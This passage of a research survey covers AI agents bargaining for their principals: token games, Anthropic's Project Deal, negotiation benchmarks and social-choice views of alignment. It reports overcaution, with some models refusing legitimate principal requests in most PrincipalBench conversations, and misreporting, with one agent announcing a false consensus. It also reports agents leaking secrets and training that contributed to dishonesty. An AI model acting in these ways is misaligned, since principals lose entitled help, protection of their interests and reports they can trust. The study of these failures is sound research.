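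The experiments also included 1,216 situations where money might burn but nobody was making a threat. The three-step method changed the models' choices there by about 1–5%, compared with about 9% for the fine-tuned models. The models were old, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and GPT-3.5 often refused to do the translation. The experiments covered only half of the problem, because a surrogate goal protects Bob only if the competitor believes his agent has it.

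### Promises that outsiders can check

It is hard to prove what an agent cares about, but easier to check whether someone kept a promise about their actions. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) therefore uses token games. Each side writes a move on a slip of paper, and both reveal their slips together. The slips matter only because both sides promised in advance to act on them in a particular way.

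*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) adds payments. In one example, two players play Chicken, but the second can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0. By default the second player never concedes, because swerving is always better.

| Moves | Ordinary game | Token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
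| Only the first dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only the second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If only the first player's slip says "dare," the second player really concedes and the first pays 3 out of the 8. Every payoff in the token game is halfway between the old payoff and 5, so the players' incentives keep the same structure. To preserve those incentives, the players must really crash with a probability of 5/12 if both slips say "dare," since a harmless clash would encourage both to dare.

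The players can avoid actual crashes by involving an outsider. They commit to always carrying out an outcome with the highest total, and use payments to give each player what they would have received if the slips had been played out. If the slips would have led to a crash, money is left over, and it goes to the outsider, who bought the right to it beforehand. In a version of Chicken where a crash lowers the total by 24 and each player dares one time in six, that right is worth 24/36, or about 0.67. The players share the sale price and don't need to make their own forecast. But the buyer profits from clashes, so the scheme works only if the buyer can't influence the players.

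In tests on 50,000 random games of each size from 3 to 9 moves per player, token games with payments offered safe improvements substantially more often than earlier methods. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) builds such improvements into programs that keep their usual strategies but can renegotiate. If those strategies would lead to a wasteful outcome and the programs' renegotiation rules are compatible, the programs switch to an outcome that is better for both. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) considers an outsider, such as a marketplace designer, who must choose which game others will play without predicting how they will play it.

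A conflict often has several safe improvements, and the sides may prefer different ones. Sauerberg and Oesterheld treat the choice among them as a new bargaining problem, with the original game as the disagreement point. Payments make more improvements possible but tend to make this choice harder, because the sides can then argue over how to divide the gains.

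## What have AI agents done when their principals' interests conflict?

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 experiment in which 69 of the company's employees let AI agents buy and sell their belongings for them. Claude, the company's AI model, interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to trade, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each agent had $100 to spend and instructions based on the interview. The agents then bargained with each other on Slack, a workplace messaging service, without consulting their principals again.

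Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once, with the same people and goods. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. People exchanged the goods afterwards for only one of the all-Opus markets, and nobody learned which one until the end. In that market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

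Opus agents sold the same item for $2.68 more on average than Haiku agents did, and bought it for $2.45 less. These differences are substantial, since the average price was about $20. People with Opus agents also completed about two more deals each. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

The participants barely noticed any difference between Opus and Haiku. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for Opus deals and 4.06 for Haiku deals. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

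The agents' instructions mattered less than the model they ran on. Sellers who told their agents to bargain aggressively received about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for higher prices in their interviews. After accounting for those higher asking prices, Anthropic found no significant effect from the instructions.

### Bargaining power without known utilities

In Project Deal, the people and goods were the same in every market and only the agents changed, so the price differences suggest that an agent's skill is a source of bargaining power, alongside patience, attitudes to risk and outside offers. Some of the effect may come from Opus being better at finding eager trading partners, rather than at haggling.

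The prices don't show how close the deals were to any bargaining solution. Suppose the bike's owner would have accepted as little as $20 and the buyer would have paid up to $56. If both value money linearly, the Nash price is $38, the price Haiku got. At $65, the buyer would lose $9. But if the limits were $30 and $100, the Nash price would be $65. Anthropic asked people what prices they had in mind, but an answer in a short interview is a weak measure of someone's real limit.

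Without the true utilities, we also can't tell how many good deals the agents missed or how many bad ones they made. One agent, for example, bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned. We can't learn this from the fairness ratings either, because 1 and 7 both mean "unfair," but to opposite sides, so a mixture of lopsided deals could still average 4.

### Why secrets can cost deals

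Even perfectly skilled agents would miss some deals that would benefit both principals if each agent kept its principal's limit secret. This follows from Myerson and Satterthwaite's 1983 theorem, discussed earlier in the example of the manufacturer and the distributor.

Suppose Alice might sell Bob a machine. Giving it up would cost her either $0 or $80, and it is worth either $100 or $20 to him. The four combinations are equally likely, and each person knows only their own figure. The table shows the total gain from a sale.

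| | Worth $100 to Bob | Worth $20 to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Costs Alice $0 | $100 | $20 |
| Costs Alice $80 | $20 | No profitable sale |

If Alice and Bob traded whenever a sale was profitable, the average gain would be (100 + 20 + 20)/4 = $35. To see whether any procedure can achieve this, suppose the machine is worth $100 to Bob but he claims it is worth $20. He then gets it only when Alice's cost is $0, which is half the time. When he gets it, he pays at most $20 on average, since otherwise a Bob who really valued it at $20 would refuse to take part. Lying therefore gains him at least $80 half the time, or $40 on average, so he will tell the truth only if the procedure gives him at least that much for doing so.

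The same reasoning applies to Alice when her cost is $0, because she could claim that it is $80. Each of them is in this strong position half the time, so the procedure must give each at least $20 on average, or $40 in total. Their trades create only $35 on average, so an outsider would have to contribute the other $5 per negotiation to make honesty worthwhile.

Without that subsidy, some profitable sales must fail. Under the best possible procedure, the sale that gains $100 still goes through, but one in six of those that gain only $20 does not. A fixed price of $50 would do worse because it would prevent all the sales that gain $20.

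*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the general theorem that no procedure can always be efficient if it must also make honesty each side's best policy, leave neither side worse off for taking part, and balance its budget. The standard version assumes that the two sides' values are independent, that both value money linearly, and that neither can be sure a profitable sale exists. The last assumption is needed because if everyone knows that Alice's cost is below $40 and Bob's value is above $60, a fixed price of $50 always works.

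The obstacle is the incentive to lie, so more intelligent agents can't overcome it by talking longer. An agent shared by Alice and Bob has the same problem unless it can check what they tell it.

### Language models against an equilibrium

Researchers can measure gains directly when they assign the utilities themselves. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, a seller makes a product for $30 a unit and a buyer resells it for $60. Only the buyer knows whether average demand will be 80 units or 40. The two take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment for up to ten rounds. The study covered 9,840 such negotiations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba.

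It compared them with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side's strategy is a best response to the other's given its beliefs, and each side updates those beliefs from the offers it sees. The table gives results for models negotiating with copies of themselves. The flagship models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max, and the baseline models came from the previous generation.

| | Agreements | Average rounds | Share of possible profit | Share after the cost of delay |
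|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 100% | 1.25 | 100% | 96.4% |
| Flagship models | 100% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% |
| Mid-tier models | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% |
| Baseline models | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% |

The flagship models almost always found a nearly efficient contract but took more than twice as many rounds as the equilibrium. How much this delay matters depends on how much value is lost by waiting. In the experiment, a side could lose between 10% and 60% of its remaining value each round. A real round between software agents takes seconds, so the last column is best read as a stress test.

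The baseline models accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, although they were instructed not to. The rate was 0.6% for mid-tier models and zero for flagship models. The study recommends that firms using weaker models check every contract's profit automatically.

The models also divided the profit differently. When a model bargained with itself, the buyer's average share was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's. Neither side had the stronger model, so these gaps suggest that some models are better, or more demanding, in one role than in the other.

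This complicates the lesson of Project Deal, where all the agents came from one company. When the study replaced GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini as the buyer, the buyer's share fell from 37.9% to 35.2%, so the stronger of two models from the same company did have an advantage. But the highly capable Qwen3-Max kept only 27% of the profit when it sold to other companies' flagship models. A firm can't assume that the model with the best general test scores will get it the best price.

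Each agent's prompt stated how patient both sides were, and these figures accounted for 90% of the variation in shares that the experiment could explain. Rubinstein's game likewise gives more to the side that loses less by waiting. But a principal can tell its agent to act patiently however much it really loses by waiting, and the study treats this as a setting that firms should choose carefully. Stated patience affected the shares here because each agent took the other's figure as fact. If firms could announce any level of patience without penalty, these announcements would deserve no more trust than an invented outside offer.

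### What a high deal rate hides

When two language models bargain, a good result for one may only mean that the other was weak. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by having each agent bargain with the same computer program. The program has a hidden limit, a level of urgency and an attitude, such as conciliatory or aggressive. A language model phrases the program's messages but doesn't influence its offers. In this test, called TERMS-Bench, each of 13 models negotiated over a single price 1,800 times. No profitable deal existed in a third of the negotiations.

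| Agent | Deals reached when possible | Average share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 61% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 53% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 19% |
| Simple rule that concedes 30% of the remaining distance each time | 99.9% | 39% |

Nearly all the recent models closed nearly all the possible deals, and almost none agreed to a price when no profitable one existed. They differed in how much they gained. Claude Opus 4.6 earned 76% of what the best strategy would have earned against this program.

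The agents also often had useful information about the other side but didn't use it well. The researchers found that every model did worse when the program's messages gave honest clues to its attitude. Friendly messages led agents to concede too much, and messages that applied pressure made their behavior brittle. In another test, the agents received an exact calculation of how likely each type of opponent was, given the offers so far. For Claude Opus 4.7, having this calculation closed only 1% of the gap to the best strategy.

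A high score in TERMS-Bench does not indicate a fair split. Both sides value money linearly and neither has an outside offer, so the Nash solution would give the agent 50% of the gain. Among the recent models, Doubao's average share is the closest to 50%, yet it ranks last. If two firms each used an agent that had learned to expect 69%, their demands would add up to 138% of the gain.

Bergemann and colleagues found that a model can make such demands and still close more deals than its rivals. In their tournament of 15,000 negotiations, five leading models played both buyer and seller against each other, and the model with the largest share of the gains also closed the most deals. It opened far from its limit and then conceded gradually, which let it find out what each opponent would accept. As a buyer, the most accommodating model got the smallest share and closed the fewest deals.

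Bergemann and colleagues also trained two small models to negotiate. Training them to imitate examples roughly doubled their share of the gains but made them reach fewer deals. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, then restored the number of deals but reduced the models' share. The researchers attribute this drop to the reward, which did not distinguish between sensibly walking away and accepting a bad deal. Training can therefore affect how hard an agent bargains before any principal gives it instructions.

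Similar totals can also come from very different behavior. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), players in groups of three traded colored chips that each valued differently. The study compared 216 people, two language models from 2024, and a program that updated its beliefs about the other players by Bayes' rule. In the version with three colors, people achieved 59% of the largest total gain that would leave nobody worse off, and GPT-4o achieved 62%. People proposed trades that looked fair, but other players often rejected them. GPT-4o made more generous offers, which other copies of GPT-4o usually accepted. The Bayesian program achieved up to 80% by making selfish offers, even though they were often rejected.

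### Has anyone measured the distance from the Nash solution?

These studies measure one side's share, the total gain, or the difference from an equilibrium. None measures the distance from the Nash solution, although researchers who assign the utilities could easily calculate it. When two sides bargain only over a price and neither has an outside offer, that distance is the difference between each side's share and one half. Researchers would have to calculate it for each deal, because an agent that takes 80% as a seller and 20% as a buyer averages 50%, the same as an agent that always splits the gain evenly.

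*From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to answering this question. In its benchmark, AgenticPay, agents bargain over contracts with several terms, such as the rent, length and utilities of an apartment lease. The price works like a side payment, so only the other terms affect the parties' total gain.

The researchers plot the agents' deals against the Pareto frontier and a curve of constant Nash product. Most deals by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 fell short of the frontier. The agents wrote fluent messages but often failed to discover which terms mattered to the other side. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 42.3 out of 100 on a measure that combines reaching a deal, creating value and doing so quickly. Scores fell by 5.7 points on average when several buyers and sellers competed.

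The Nash product alone doesn't show whether a deal wasted some of the possible gain or divided it unevenly. If two sides realize the whole possible gain but divide it 70–30, the product is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, or 84% of the maximum of 0.25. If they divide the gain evenly but realize only 90% of it, the product is 0.45 × 0.45, or 81% of the maximum. A useful report would give the total gain and its division separately.

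Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar (2026), in *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery*, test a system that takes a description of both sides and directly generates a pair of utilities, using a method better known from image generation. Its score for what they call Nash efficiency was 99.45% on artificial problems, and 88.67% and 54.24% on two collections of negotiations between people. An arbitrator could use the system as a calculator, but it doesn't negotiate, so its scores don't show what two opposed agents would agree on.

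These price negotiations couldn't show which rule an agent follows, even with perfect measurement, because the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules all choose the same deal when the sides can pay each other. To distinguish the rules, researchers would need problems like the three-option example, with no payments and a bent frontier. The 2021 experiments with separately trained agents included problems without payments where rules conflicted, but the agents were simple game-playing programs. The language models that favored the Nash product in *Intuitions of Compromise* were judging other people's conflicts.

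Developers could instead require agents to follow a fixed procedure. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) tested this in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, using two models and 30 trials per condition. When the agents talked freely, they reached a deal in about 97% of trials with one model and 93% with the other. A structured exchange of offers raised both figures to 100%, and software that checked each message before delivery made the results more consistent.

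The researchers also ran an auction in which each agent does best by bidding exactly what the item is worth to its principal. One model did so in every trial, while the other usually came close but bid the exact value in only 3.3% of trials. The item still always went to the agent that valued it most. Even when honesty is the best strategy, a language model may not be honest, so developers have to test the model and the procedure together. A third task, in which three agents had to divide goods fairly, had a success rate of only 4.2%.

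### Keeping a principal's secrets

An agent can reach an efficient deal and still betray its principal. Suppose the seller of a used car would accept $12,000 and the buyer would pay $14,000. Any price in that range gives a total gain of $2,000. But if the seller's agent reveals the minimum, the buyer can offer $12,000 and keep the entire gain.

Li and Shi built a test called PrincipalBench to measure an agent's loyalty to its principal. The agent receives a confidential briefing from its principal and then talks to another language model, which plays a counterparty that asks questions, flatters or invents deadlines. The agent can fail by stating a secret, giving in to pressure, or hinting at weakness, for instance by saying that the seller is "pretty motivated." It can also fail by putting a secret in a document it drafts or revealing what a third party said in confidence. Refusing a legitimate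 request from its own principal also counts as a failure, so an agent can't pass by refusing everything.

The 13 models fell into two main groups. Nine of them, including versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, failed between 5.5% and 19.5% of the time. GPT-5-mini, GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-27B failed 54% to 75% of the time, and GLM-4.6 was in between at 46%. The three worst models failed mostly by refusing legitimate requests, which they did in 67% of conversations. They revealed a secret in only 3%, compared with 12% for the nine better models.

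Better instructions helped only some models. Li and Shi wrote seven rules, including treating the counterparty as a stranger whose claims the agent can't verify and never making an offer at the principal's private limit. In one set of tests, these rules cut Qwen3-32B's failures from 25% to 12%, but they didn't help the models that already refused too much. The rules also led some agents to mistake their own principal for the counterparty. In 12 tests designed to provoke this mistake, labeling each message with the reader's role reduced the number of cases from nine to three.

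Every method Li and Shi tried either reduced leaks but increased unnecessary refusals, or did the reverse. They argue that this is a structural limit, but much of their evidence comes from training models with only 8 billion parameters, so the limit may not apply to larger models. They also cite a similar trade-off at Anthropic, which reported that training Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and resistance to adversarial agents had contributed to dishonesty. Anthropic dropped this training for Opus 4.8, which was more honest but easier to scam and worse at negotiating.

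Loyalty also reduces what the two sides gain together. The Myerson–Satterthwaite problem arises because each side can gain by hiding its limit. Agents that guard their principals' limits perfectly will protect their principals' share of the deals they make, but will inevitably lose some deals that both principals would have wanted.

### One agent with several users

A shared agent can't simply be loyal to one side. Yang and colleagues tested 26 models on three tasks in which one assistant serves several people in an organization:

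- **Conflicting instructions.** The assistant decides which requests to accept, based on the users' authority and the organization's goals, and then carries them out.
- **Restricted information.** It answers questions from authorized users and withholds the same information from others, some of whom lie about their authority.
- **Scheduling.** It finds a meeting time that suits everyone, often by asking people for details they haven't given.

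| Model | Accepts the right requests | Carries them out | Protects restricted information | Serves authorized users | Schedules the meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 82.5 | 100.0 | 61.2 | 59.7 |

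Nearly every model became less accurate when its users' requests conflicted. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out 94.2% of instructions correctly when the requests were compatible and 86.8% when they conflicted. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 86% to 62%.

The results for restricted information resemble those of PrincipalBench. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never revealed anything to the wrong person but often failed to help people who had a right to the information. Protection also weakened as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5's score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 by the tenth, so a short test would have overstated its safety.

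Scheduling was the hardest task, and even GLM-5.3 failed a fifth of the time. Some weaker models settled on a time before hearing from everyone. In one case, Llama-3-70B announced a consensus although a participant had said the time was impossible.

*Harness-MU* (Fan, Nie and Dai, 2026) moved some of these decisions out of the language model. Ordinary software first looks up what each user may see and whose instructions take priority. The language model then writes each user's reply separately, and a final check blocks any reply that contains a word or phrase listed as forbidden. In tests with four models on the first two tasks, this system prevented leaks under every attack the researchers tried and raised the score for helpfulness to users by 0.28 to 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, a reply that hints at forbidden information in different words might get past the final check.

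These systems enforce an answer that the organization's rules, such as those about rank, have already determined. Fan and colleagues' formal objective is again a weighted sum, with weights that depend on rank. The scheduling task treats the participants as equals, but the assistant only has to find a time that everyone can attend. The tests therefore don't show what a model would do when its principals are equals and no option satisfies everyone.

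Developers already combine conflicting preferences when they train a model on feedback from many people. In the usual method, people choose between pairs of answers, and the developer uses all their choices to train one reward function that scores every answer. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, show that, with unlimited data and a fully flexible reward function, this method ranks answers by their Borda count, which is how often people prefer an answer to a randomly chosen alternative. The Borda count weights everyone equally and treats each person's utility for an answer as the fraction of alternatives they like less. If half the people ranked plans A, B and C as Alice does and half as Bob does, all three plans would tie, and if 51% agreed with Alice, plan A would win. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact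 Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, used real preferences about kidney allocation, food distribution, chatbot answers and trolley problems to compare the effects of other methods, including limiting the harm to any person or group, helping whoever is worst off, and following the preferences of one randomly chosen person. They measure harm relative to choosing between answers at random, so a limit of zero harm works like individual rationality, with random choice as the disagreement point. Halpern and colleagues also discuss "Nash learning," which trains a model on pairwise preferences without first reducing them to a single reward. It is named after Nash's equilibrium and does not use his bargaining solution.
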